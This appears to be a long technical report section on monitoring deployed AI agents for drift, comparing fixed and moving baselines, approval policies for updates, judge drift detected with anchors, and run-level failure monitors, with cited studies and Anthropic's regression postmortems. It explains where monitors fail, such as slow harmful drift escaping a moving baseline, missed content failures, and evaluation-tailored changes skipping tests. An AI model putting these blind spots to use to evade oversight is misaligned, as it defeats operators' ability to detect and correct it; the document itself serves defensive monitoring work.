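Suppose the support agent's error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, from 5% to 10% in 100 days. The operator checks each day's 200 runs. With a fixed baseline of 5%, the operator flags the agent at 20 errors, which an unchanged agent reaches on 0.27% of days. With a moving baseline, the operator compares the day's errors with the daily average of the previous ten days and sets the limit to give the same false alarm rate.

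The ten-day average describes the agent as it was 5.5 days ago. In that time the error rate rises by 0.275 points, or about half an error in 200 runs. Daily errors vary by three or four through chance alone, so the difference is hard to detect. The chance of a flag stays at about 0.4% a day throughout the rise, even when the error rate reaches 10%.

| Error rate | Flags with a fixed baseline | Flags with a moving baseline |
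|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% for 100 days | 24% chance of at least one | 24% chance of at least one |
| Doubles overnight | Over 99% within a week | Roughly 85% within ten days, then only at the false alarm rate |
| Doubles over 100 days | 50% by day 35, 97% by day 60 | About 34% by day 100 |

A moving baseline therefore works fairly well for sudden changes, but its 34% for the slow rise is only ten points above the figure for an agent that never changed.

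The fixed baseline detects the slow rise in errors, but it would flag a harmless rise just as early, such as one caused by a new product that brought harder questions. By day 100 it would be flagging more than half of all days, and a reviewer who already knew the cause would soon stop reading the flags.

### Fixed and moving control charts in a simulation

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tried both kinds of baseline on a group of five agents that learn from one another. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each had its own database of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had answers that never changed. The other ten resembled questions about the weather or a share price, and each had a 4% chance of getting a new answer at every step. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and had to get the rest by asking the other agents.

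The agents had to keep changing to do their job. Those that did not replace old answers with newer ones quickly fell to about 20% accuracy on the ten changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent information did much better.

To monitor the whole group, Helm and colleagues turned all the agents' answers into embeddings and measured how far apart the group was at each pair of time steps. They then reduced these distances to one number per step, so that steps with similar answers have similar numbers. The control limits are

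average ± k × standard deviation

where both the average and the standard deviation come from a reference window. The fixed window covered steps 100 to 300. The moving window covered the latest 200 steps.

The number drifted below its old average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit with the fixed window, although the agents were only learning, but it stayed mostly within the limits with the moving window. The comparison covers one simulated history and gives no false alarm rates, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

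A short moving window adapts quickly but gives a poor estimate of normal variation. For normally distributed data and limits at three standard deviations, the formula Helm and colleagues derive gives a false alarm rate of 1.9% with a window of ten observations and 0.3% with a window of 200.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline can reveal a lasting shift for only a limited time. After the monitored number shifts by a constant amount, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate once the window contains only shifted values. The proof assumes independent observations whose distribution moves without changing shape. CUSUM, the running total of small deviations, has the same weakness if its reference comes from recent data, although the total still includes deviations added while the shift was entering the window. In Fernandez's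 simulation of tool drift, a score based on a rolling reference likewise peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270.

They also prove, under further assumptions about how misbehaviour affects the monitored number, that a sufficiently slow harmful change can escape a moving baseline.

Helm and colleagues conclude from these results that there is a trade-off between learning and security. A moving baseline tolerates legitimate learning but misses some harmful drift, while a fixed baseline detects harmful drift but also flags legitimate learning. Their proofs do not establish all of this. A moving baseline also flags legitimate changes if they are sudden, so a product launch that abruptly changes how often the agent uses each tool would look just like a fault. Helm and colleagues also write that a legitimate shift beyond a fixed limit triggers an alarm with a probability approaching 1. But for normally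 distributed data, a shift that only just exceeds the limit triggers an alarm on a single check about half the time, though repeated checks would soon trigger one.

Comparing the agent with a fixed baseline shows how much its behavior has changed, while comparing it with a moving baseline shows how fast it is changing, but neither comparison shows whether the change is legitimate.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off holds for every possible monitor "under appropriate regularity conditions", which they do not specify. Their theorems cover only control charts for a single number that summarises how similar the answers are, and some monitors have better information. In their simulation, falling accuracy on the 40 questions with permanent answers could not have been legitimate learning, so an operator who knew those answers could have separated some harmful changes from harmless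 ones. It is still unknown whether an adversary could get around every such check.

The proved results also apply only loosely to practice. They require the monitored number to be independent from step to step when nothing is wrong, and Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulation violates this. The researchers calculated each value using data from the whole simulation, including later steps, so a live monitor would need a modified calculation. The agents were also simple, with one model, one prompt template and no tools beyond the database.

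### Separate baselines for separate tasks

Some apparent drift comes entirely from a change in what users ask for. Suppose refunds account for 10% of the support agent's tool calls. When the agent handles a refund, its calls are 15% search, 25% read, 32.5% write and 27.5% send. For all other requests, its calls are 65% search, 25% read, 7.5% write and 2.5% send. Together these give the usual mix of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

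After the holidays, refunds rise to 30% of calls. The overall mix becomes 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, the same shift used as a test case in earlier sections. With 200 calls and an exactly known baseline, that shift is well above the 5% threshold, even though the agent handles each request as it did before. If the operator kept separate baselines for refunds and for everything else, neither would show any drift.

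*MI9*, the governance framework by Wang and colleagues, compares the agent with a baseline for its current goal. When the agent declares a new goal, the framework adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information support the declaration. Without this check, an agent could excuse any change in its behaviour by declaring a new goal. For a goal with little history, the framework uses the baseline of a similar goal or starts with conservative thresholds.

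There is little evidence for this design. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios for which a language model had written the agents' logs. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. But this result is for all six of its components together, including permission checks and rules about the order of actions. They did not test drift detection alone or compare separate baselines with a single one.

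Li provides better evidence from a monitor that uses an AI judge to score a product's answers. In a semi-synthetic test, answers got worse on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, whether the judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. Monitors that tracked each topic separately detected it at all three rates.

As with error rates, splitting the data by task leaves few observations in each group. If refunds are 10% of calls, the operator has to wait ten times as long to fill a window with refund calls. Separate baselines also don't address slow change within a task, so the operator still has to choose between a fixed and a moving baseline for each one.

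### Using both baselines and approving updates

An operator can check an agent against both a fixed and a moving baseline to help work out how and when it changed. If both checks flag a change, the agent has probably changed suddenly and recently. If only the fixed baseline check does, the change was slow or happened some time ago. If only the moving baseline check does, the agent may have returned to its approved behaviour, for instance after engineers fixed a bug. The two checks must share the false alarm budget, and a person still has to decide whether a slow change is acceptable.

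If a flagged change is acceptable, the operator needs to set a new fixed baseline, or the flags will continue. But replacing the baseline too easily turns it into a moving one. Suppose the operator approves a new baseline every quarter as long as the error rate has risen by no more than one percentage point since the last one. After five quarters, the error rate could rise from 5% to 10% with every update approved.

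Medical regulators know a version of this problem as "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. One policy compared each version only with the last approved one, and accepted the new version if tests showed that it was better on sensitivity or specificity and no more than five points worse on the other. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. Individual updates were therefore acceptable under the policy, but both measures became significantly worse than at the start.

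Comparing every version only with the original also worked poorly. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing only with the original did about as badly as approving everything, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still look acceptable beside the original.

Policies that compared each proposal with all the earlier approved versions, or with a series of proven improvements, kept bad approvals under control but were slower to accept good updates. When every proposal brought a large improvement, the final version under one of these policies was about 4% worse on average than under the policy that compared proposals only with the last version.

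These guarantees hold only under stable conditions. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the stricter policies performed poorly when the ranking of the versions changed over time. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that such methods control errors only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution for the whole period. Those conditions don't hold when an operator wants a new baseline because users' requests have changed.

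Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, applies similar ideas to agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories or tools. An update must do better than the current version on at least one main objective. It must also score no more than ε below a fixed reference on each ability the operator wants to protect. To replace the reference, the operator runs a "bridge test" on fresh data, which has to show that the new reference scores no more than ρ below the old one. After K replacements, the total loss since the first reference is at most

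ε + ρ<sub>1</sub> + ρ<sub>2</sub> + … + ρ<sub>K</sub>

except with the small probability that one of the tests gave a wrong answer. If ε and every ρ are one percentage point, the support agent's error rate could still rise from 5% to 10% after four replacements. The formula makes the accumulated loss visible, but to prevent it the operator has to cap the total as well as each step. The individual losses also add up only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same distribution of tasks.

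The same bookkeeping works for the tool mix if the operator uses the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike KL or PSI, this is a true distance, so the total change cannot exceed the sum of the steps. On its scale of 0 to 1, four approved changes of 0.03 could move the mix by up to 0.12, slightly more than the support agent's shift of 0.114.

Lonkar's tests need a lot of data because they use Hoeffding's inequality and divide one error budget among all future updates. For three measures, a 5% error budget and a true effect 0.10 better than required, his planning formula gives 84,564 observations per measure for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. At 200 observations a day, the first test would take about 14 months. Lonkar describes these numbers as conservative. In his simulation, no harmful update passed, and the tests accepted between 53% and 76% of the good updates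 with 5,000 observations in each of two samples and all of them with 20,000.

The second sample compares an automatic evaluator with a more trustworthy scoring procedure. When Lonkar deliberately made that sample unrepresentative, at least one harmful update passed in each of 3,000 simulated campaigns. He did not simulate a change of reference or test the method on a real agent.

### Revalidation after a known change

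Some events may make the old baseline invalid for comparison. Narayanan and Nagaraj require an operator to suspend an agent as soon as the provider releases a new version of its model. The operator then discards the approved reasoning baseline and the recent runs, collects a new baseline, recalculates the threshold and lets the agent return only after it passes validation. They allow no exceptions in the two riskiest tiers. A top-tier agent needs at least 500 new validated runs.

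They treat a changed system prompt in the same way. A registry stores a hash of each approved prompt (a short code that changes if the text does). The system compares this with the hash of the prompt in use at every run for the top tier, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the lowest. A mismatch suspends the agent. Updating the embedding model also invalidates every baseline built with the old version, because the old and new vectors are not comparable. They advise operators to stay on one version and to recompute all the baselines together when they change it.

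The simulation did not change the model, prompt or embedding model, so these rules are untested. They are still reasonable, because an approved set of reasoning embeddings from one model may be a poor guide to what is normal for another, and the threshold may not transfer either.

The rules help only if the operator knows something has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj check the provider's listed version every hour for the top tier and every week for the lowest, but a version name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An operator therefore has to keep monitoring behaviour between announced updates.

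Revalidation can also hide gradual decline. The operator checks whether the updated agent is acceptable and then makes its behaviour the new baseline, without measuring how much it differs from the old one. Over several model updates, this could produce the same creep as in Feng and colleagues' simulation. The operator could reduce this risk, at least for error rates and tool use, by running the old and new versions on the same tasks, as in Lonkar's bridge test, but only while the old version is still available.

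### Has the measuring instrument drifted?

Even with a good baseline, an operator may mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the agent. Many operators use a language model as a judge to score their agent's answers. The judge is usually another company's model, so it can change without notice too. If its scores fall, the agent may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if the judge stays the same.

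Li's *Who Drifted* separates the two explanations with the fixed set of human-rated answers mentioned earlier, which Li calls "anchors". After every few new answers, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. Because the anchors and their human ratings never change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

The monitor runs two sets of e-processes, the running bets against "no change" described earlier. One set looks for a fall in the scores of new answers, and the other looks for a change in the anchor gap in either direction. Li combines them as follows:

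- If neither raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm, the verdict is that the judge has changed, provided this happens before the product alarm or within a set number of answers after it.
- If the product alarm comes and the anchors stay quiet for that long, the verdict is that the product has changed.

The waiting period in the last two rules, called the guard window, is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which may set off the product alarm first.

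Li tested this on 1,498 rated answers from an AI assistant, using 200 anchors and rescoring one after every five new answers. To imitate an unannounced update, he replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. He also tested the original model with a stricter prompt that reserved the top mark for flawless work. He then repeated the experiment on a set of summaries with the same settings. The table shows how often the verdict was that the judge had changed.

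| Change to the judge | Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 50 answers | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The result of 60 out of 60 is a little less impressive than it looks. The 97% detection rate reported earlier for the same change is 58 of 60, probably because the alarm came before the judge had changed in two runs. The lenient model also could not have caused a false product alarm, since the product monitor detects only falling scores. Li acknowledges this and treats the stricter prompt as the real test of attribution.

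With the stricter prompt and the longer guard window, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in the ten remaining runs. It did better on the summaries because the prompt lowered their scores more, by 0.10 to 0.23 compared with mostly 0.04 to 0.15 for the assistant's answers. Evidence from the anchors therefore accumulated faster.

In half of the 120 runs, the product had also got worse. In such cases the monitor reports only the change in the judge, and Li counts that as correct because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. An operator who receives this verdict still has to recalibrate the judge and check the product again.

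The two simpler detectors described earlier did much worse on the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test's false alarm rate was 67% on the summaries, little better than its 75% on the other dataset, and in 16 of 60 runs with a real change, its first alarm came before the change. The calibrated Page–Hinkley detector missed most switches to the lenient model on both datasets.

### What anchors cost

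Li estimates that the full monitor costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer. Of that, about 12.5 points go to a cheap judge that scores everything, 30 to the strong judge's sample of new answers, and 20 to the anchors. A cheaper version costs 21% but misses most product declines.

At Li's prices, scoring all 200 of the support agent's daily runs with the strong judge would cost about 31 cents a day, assuming about 600 input tokens per answer. Long agent logs would cost more to score, but the human ratings would probably still be the main expense.

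Using too few anchors can lead an operator to roll back an agent that has not got worse. With 50 anchors and one rescoring after every 20 answers, the monitor detected the switch to the lenient model in only 7% of runs. In a test with a large artificial drop in the judge's scores and a guard window of 50 answers, it attributed the drop to the agent in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. The guard window requires no extra ratings, but at 200 runs a day, waiting for 300 answers delays a verdict against the agent by a day and a half.

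Anchors also go out of date. If the company changes its refund policy, an answer that people once rated as excellent may now be wrong, and a judge given the new policy will rate it lower. The monitor would report this as a change in the judge. Li recommends rating the anchors again from time to time, so the team has to decide when to update them as well as the agent's baseline.

Li's anchors cover all topics together, so they are less sensitive to a change that affects only one, such as a change in how the judge scores code. They also test the judge only on the kinds of answers in the stored set. If the agent adopts a new style that the judge favours, the agent's scores rise while the anchor scores stay the same.

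The same idea works for an embedding model and takes almost no effort. The operator can store a few texts with their vectors and embed the texts again every day. The stored vectors are the reference, so people don't need to rate anything, and a clear difference between the stored and new vectors means that the measuring tool has changed.

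## How well do these thresholds work on real agents?

Most tests on live agents look for failures within a single run, and few measure drift across runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested several monitors on 2,823 agent runs across four models and three frameworks. Detection varied widely with the type of failure, and a threshold calibrated on one model was useless on another.

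Dubey injected most of the failures partway through a run, for example by corrupting a tool's result, so the step at which each of these began is known. It is less clear how realistic the rest of the setup was, because Dubey counts 770 runs with real tools in one passage, says all 2,823 used them in another, and lists mock tools among the study's limitations.

### A threshold read from healthy runs

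The main monitor learns to predict the next step of a healthy run and treats a large prediction error as a sign of trouble. It describes each step with at least 43 numbers in three channels: 32 for the text, 4 for the model's confidence in its words, and 7 for the action, its latency, output length and any errors. An echo-state network, a neural network with fixed random connections, summarises the steps so far, and a linear formula predicts the next step from that summary. Only the linear formula needs fitting, which takes 1.7 seconds.

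Each of the three channels has its own running total (CUSUM), which adds z(q<sub>t</sub>) − κ at step t. q<sub>t</sub> is the prediction error, z expresses it relative to healthy runs, and κ is an allowance that lets the total fall while errors are ordinary. The run's score is the largest of the three totals, so a change in one channel counts in full even if the other two are steady. In a simulation, a network that needs more compute did better than the echo-state network once it had the same separate totals, so accumulating the errors seems to matter more than the choice of predictor.

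To set the threshold, Dubey records the highest score reached in each of a separate set of healthy calibration runs. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these peaks exceed. The budget therefore covers all the checks in a run and allows for correlation between steps. The false-alarm rate would exceed the budget if production runs were much longer than the calibration runs, because each run would have more chances to cross the threshold.

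Dubey accepts calibration sets of as few as 15 healthy runs, but limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 19. The same minimum applies to the number of windows when a threshold is set from an agent's past windows.

### Detection by type of failure

The table shows how often the monitor caught injected failures across nine datasets, not all of which contained every type of failure. "Goal drift" here means that the agent leaves its task during one run, which is different from drift in the agent's behaviour over many runs.

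| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100%, and at least 55% on seven of nine datasets |
| Goal drift | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor detects failures well when the agent's actions change, but poorly when only the content changes. Dubey added nine measures of content, such as how well a tool's result matches the query, which raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58%. The new measures made no difference in frameworks where the corruption left the result's text unchanged. A wrong but plausible number remains undetectable without an outside reference.

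Every monitor of this kind also failed to detect slow goal drift. If the agent changes a little at each step, the next step stays easy to predict from the last few, much as a moving baseline adjusts to a slow rise in errors. CUSUM should help by adding up small errors, but only if they exceed the allowance κ.

Detection also depends on how long a run continues after the failure begins. Dubey compared the monitor with a Mahalanobis distance that does not use earlier steps. When at most three steps followed the start of the failure, the monitor caught 9 percentage points more failures. With nine or more steps, the advantage grew to 40 points. This effect also explains most of the gap between two models on long research tasks, where the monitor caught 57% of failures by a Qwen model and 38% by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini runs typically ended four steps after the failure began, compared with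 eight for Qwen. For failures with the same number of remaining steps, the rates were 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

Failures that were not injected were much harder to detect. In 30 runs at a high temperature, the agents failed 11 times. Seven of these failures were silent aborts, which the monitor cannot detect, though a five-line check for an empty or unfinished answer caught all seven. In three others, the agent made up a count, and the monitor caught one. Overall, the monitor ranked the failed runs as less suspicious than the healthy ones, and it flagged 36% of healthy runs even with a threshold calibrated at the same temperature. Eleven failures are a small sample, but tests with injected failures probably overstate how well the monitor would work in service.

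Dubey then fixed the design of a follow-up study in advance, requiring at least ten fabrications. Only two occurred in 55 runs, so Dubey makes no claim about detecting fabrications.

### Why a good ranking can come with a bad threshold

Dubey also tried the monitor on two datasets from other researchers. The AUROC, a common measure for such tests, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC describes how the scores rank the runs and does not depend on any threshold.

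On AFTraj-2K, with 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745. Yet with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about the same share as flagging 5% of runs at random. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.745 would correspond to a detection rate of about 24%. The actual rate was probably lower because a few healthy runs had extreme scores, which pushed the threshold beyond the scores of most failed runs.

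Short runs were part of the problem. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure's start, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 53 runs had nine or more steps left after the failure started. The monitor caught about half of them, roughly 27 of its 37 detections.

On ATBench, which labels runs "safe" or "unsafe", the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs. It again did better on actions than on content, catching 51% of runs where the agent used more privileges than it should have and 4% of runs with inaccurate information. An operator therefore cannot predict how well a threshold will work from an AUROC and has to measure detection at that threshold.

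Moving a threshold between models gave even worse results. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. The AUROC fell to 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on the Llama model's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. This supports Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule that an agent needs a new baseline and threshold when its model changes.

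### Checking the answer directly

For some tasks, an operator can check the result directly and needs no threshold. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates a stated total from the tool results the agent received, and another that confirms the agent made every call the task requires. The table compares both checks with the monitor on the same runs, at a low temperature of 0.2.

| Method | Failures caught | Correct runs flagged |
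|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Check of totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Both checks | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in these runs, so the comparison favours the checks. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 correct runs. They raised no false alarms in 127 correct runs altogether. Their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.3%, but that is far below the monitor's. The checks also caught all 110 of the Llama model's failures without adjustment.

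A third check tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted results, nearly always within one step. Such checks can only cover what someone can write down in advance, which is easier for an agent that adds up invoices, where the total can be recalculated, than for one that writes apologies to customers.

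Dubey planned to send suspicious runs to a language model, which can judge what fixed checks cannot, and assumed it would catch 90% of failures. When Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on 161 prompts, it caught 55%, with 5% false alarms. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted tool results, while the monitor caught every corrupted result on the same dataset. Using both would cover more types of failure than either alone.

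### From failed runs to drift

An operator can use a monitor that flags individual runs to detect drift by counting how many of the latest 200 runs it flags. The threshold for this count comes from the same binomial calculation used for the support agent's error count.

Suppose 5% of an agent's runs fail and this share doubles to 10%. Using Dubey's rates for catching failures and flagging correct runs, and a false alarm budget of 5% per window, the results are as follows:

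| What the operator counts | Expected count before | Expected count after | Count needed for a flag | Windows flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged by the monitor | 38 | 41 | 48 | 14% |
| Runs caught by the check of totals | 6 | 12 | 11 | 66% |
| Runs caught by both checks | 10 | 19 | 16 | 82% |
| Actual failures | 10 | 20 | 16 | 86% |

The monitor does poorly because most of its flags are false alarms, which hide the extra failures. The check of totals catches only slightly more failures than the monitor but detects the doubling almost five times as often. For detecting drift across runs, a low false alarm rate on each run can therefore matter more than a high catch rate.

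If the monitor normally flags 5% of healthy runs and a change of model raises that to 75%, as the switch from Qwen to Llama did, an operator would notice within about a dozen runs. This result makes the monitor useless for finding failed runs but sensitive to a change of model. It would not show whether the new model is worse. Dubey did not test a minor update within one version, which would probably raise the rate of flagged runs much less.

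### Repairing a flagged run

Dubey also tested what an operator should do after a flag. The test took 55 flagged runs with wrong answers, returned each to the last step where the agent gathered facts, and had the model continue from there with one of several messages. Each figure is the average of three repeats.

| Message to the model | Wrong runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None, only a new attempt | 16% |
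| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The check's finding, including the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The new attempt without a message serves as the control, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. A fifth strategy, which adapted its response, recovered 21%. After correction for five comparisons, only naming the failed check was clearly better than the control. Giving the model more information did not help, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%, and it broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them.

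Repairing runs after the monitor's alarms was less successful. In 25 live runs with injected failures, a retry fixed four of five cases of goal drift but no other type of failure. When a tool is broken, a retry returns the same broken result. The alarm still helped with loops by ending the run after 10 steps instead of 30. When a changed tool causes drift across many runs, retrying each one costs money and doesn't fix the tool.

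### A single threshold compared with accumulated evidence

Within one short sequence, a simple limit on the latest score can work about as well as CUSUM and e-processes, which accumulate evidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on step-by-step solutions to maths problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and single harmful or harmless replies. None of these tests involved an agent with tools. A second model scored the output for safety after each step, and the simple monitor raised an alarm the first time the score fell below a limit λ.

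They set λ from n safe examples. For each possible limit, R is the share of those examples that would have caused an alarm. The monitor uses the highest limit for which

(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm budget. For a 5% budget, n must again be at least 19. The rule keeps false alarms within the budget on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A stricter version keeps them within it for all but a small share of those sets, which suits an operator who has only one.

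Both versions stayed within their budgets in every experiment. One of the two e-process monitors exceeded its budget on solutions by the weaker of two maths models, at settings of 5% and 10%. It has to estimate the distribution of scores at every step, and errors in those estimates may be the cause. On the maths problems, the simple limits caught roughly as many wrong solutions as the e-processes and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through. This comparison slightly favours the simple limits, because the average delay covers only the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches failures with late signs will look slower.

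The choice of score mattered more than the choice of monitor. With false alarms limited to 30%, a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solver's confidence in its own words caught about half. Few operators could accept that many false alarms, and a stricter limit would lower both detection rates. Dubey's results also suggest that confidence is a weak signal, since removing its channel had no effect on detection. On harmful text, Schirmer and colleagues caught almost everything with a scorer trained for that task, but less than 80% with a general safety model on a different dataset.

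### Nautilus Compass

The evidence for Nautilus Compass, Wang's monitor for coding agents, is weaker. It scores only the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. Its AUROC on 100 synthetic prompts was initially 0.84. Wang then rephrased ten of the examples it got wrong and added them to the descriptions of bad behaviour that the monitor uses for comparison. On the same 100 prompts, the AUROC was then 0.92.

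Wang's abstract also gives an AUROC of 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions, labelled by a separate language model. But the section describing this test gives no result and leaves it for a later version. With only 50 prompts of each kind, small differences mean little. For example, random scores should give an AUROC of 0.5, but they gave 0.44 on the synthetic set.

In use, many false alerts came from automatic notices that the coding tool inserts about finished tasks and timeouts. The monitor treated these as user prompts. Wang estimates that filtering them out removed about 80% of false alerts. Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed this as cleanly.

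Wang also added the alerts to the prompts of six models to test whether this improved their behaviour. The models became better at resisting fabrication, but three other measures did not change significantly.

### A monitor that never sees the failures

A threshold cannot help if failures occur where nobody measures outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) simulates a company that uses evaluations to decide which changes to its AI product to release. The company immediately releases changes with a large gain on the evaluation, drops those with a large loss, and sends the rest to an A/B test, which compares real users with and without the change. It requires that at most 10% of the immediate releases fail to benefit users.

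Partway through the simulation, higher evaluation scores start to predict worse results for users once the gain exceeds two percentage points, as might happen if developers had learned to tailor agents to the evaluation. The share of immediate releases without a benefit rises to 31%, or about six harmful releases per period.

A sequential monitor of the A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7% of simulated histories. It had raised false alarms in 4.7% of them before the break, so the 1.7% detection rate is no evidence that it responded to the break. The harmful changes mostly skipped the A/B test, which left the monitor almost nothing to detect. Schultzberg proves that no test on the remaining data can detect a break that affects only the immediate releases.

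The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random share of the immediate releases as well. When 40% were tested, the same type of monitor detected the break in 96% of histories, typically after three and a half periods, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. At about 19 immediate releases per period, this required roughly 27 extra tests before the alarm. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per history.

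The simulation is about product changes, but the support agent could have the same problem. If people read only the answers that an AI judge rates poorly, they won't notice when the judge starts to rate bad answers highly. Reading a random sample of all answers would reveal the problem.

### Rath's simulated figures

Some of the most specific numbers about agent drift come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows. Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, when the stability index fell below 0.85. By 500 interactions, drift had affected 53% of the simulated financial agents, 40% of the compliance agents and 32% of the business automation agents.

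Rath labels these figures as simulated, so they don't come from deployed agents. They depend on the assumed rate of decline and on the monitor's settings. A quarter of the onsets came within 52 interactions, barely more than the 50 needed to fill the monitor's first window. The median probably covers only the workflows that drifted, since most workflows in two of the three fields had not drifted by interaction 500.

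Papers that cite Rath's simulated results can present them as observed data. Marín and Chaudhary, for example, cite the median of 73 under the heading "Anchoring to observed data" to support their claim that agents without adaptive controls become unsafe within hundreds of operations. They mention that Rath simulated the workflows, but a simulation cannot show how quickly real agents drift.

### What revealed real regressions

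Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two periods in which its products got worse. In both, user complaints led engineers to faults that evaluations and internal checks had missed.

The first period was August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run its models. One sent requests to the wrong type of server, another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most likely next word. The second period, in spring 2026, involved the three changes to Claude Code described earlier: lower reasoning effort, lost reasoning and shorter replies. The table also lists the telemetry each fault was likely to shift, judging from how the fault worked.

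| Fault | Time until the first fix | Telemetry likely to shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, 2025 | 30 days | Type of server used |
| Stray characters, 2025 | 8 days | Language of the output |
| Discarded words, 2025 | About 10 days | Nothing obvious |
| Lower effort, 2026 | 34 days | Length of reasoning, latency |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Cache use, cost |
| Shorter replies, 2026 | 4 days | Length of replies |

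The server fault shows why small changes are hard to detect from outside. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if every affected request had failed, an agent's error rate would have risen only from 5% to 5.8%. Detecting that rise with a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power takes about 9,500 runs, or 48 days for the support agent. In the worst hour, after a routine change to how requests were distributed, the fault affected 16% of requests, and about 45 runs would have been enough to detect it.

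Anthropic had far more data than that but lacked a good measure of quality. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, a test for unexpected characters, and a plan to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

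In 2026, Anthropic tested an instruction to shorten replies for several weeks and found no loss of quality. Only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. A small daily evaluation can easily miss a drop of that size. If a model solves about 80% of tasks, an evaluation of 50 tasks has a standard error of almost six percentage points, and reliably detecting a fall to 77% would take about 2,000 tasks.

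Human and automated code reviews missed the bug that discarded reasoning, as did several kinds of automated test, because it affected only sessions that had been idle and an unrelated change hid it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff used different builds from the public, so their own experience didn't reliably show what users were experiencing.

Discarding the reasoning also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A drift monitor with a separate threshold on cost per session for sessions that had been idle might have raised an alarm before engineers understood the cause of the bug.

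For the other two changes in 2026, an alarm would only have confirmed that the change had taken effect, because Anthropic had shortened the reasoning and the replies on purpose. But it underestimated the harm. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, responded to complaints by saying that Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort because users thought the agent used too many tokens. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly lower performance at that setting, but users noticed enough of a difference that the company reversed the change.

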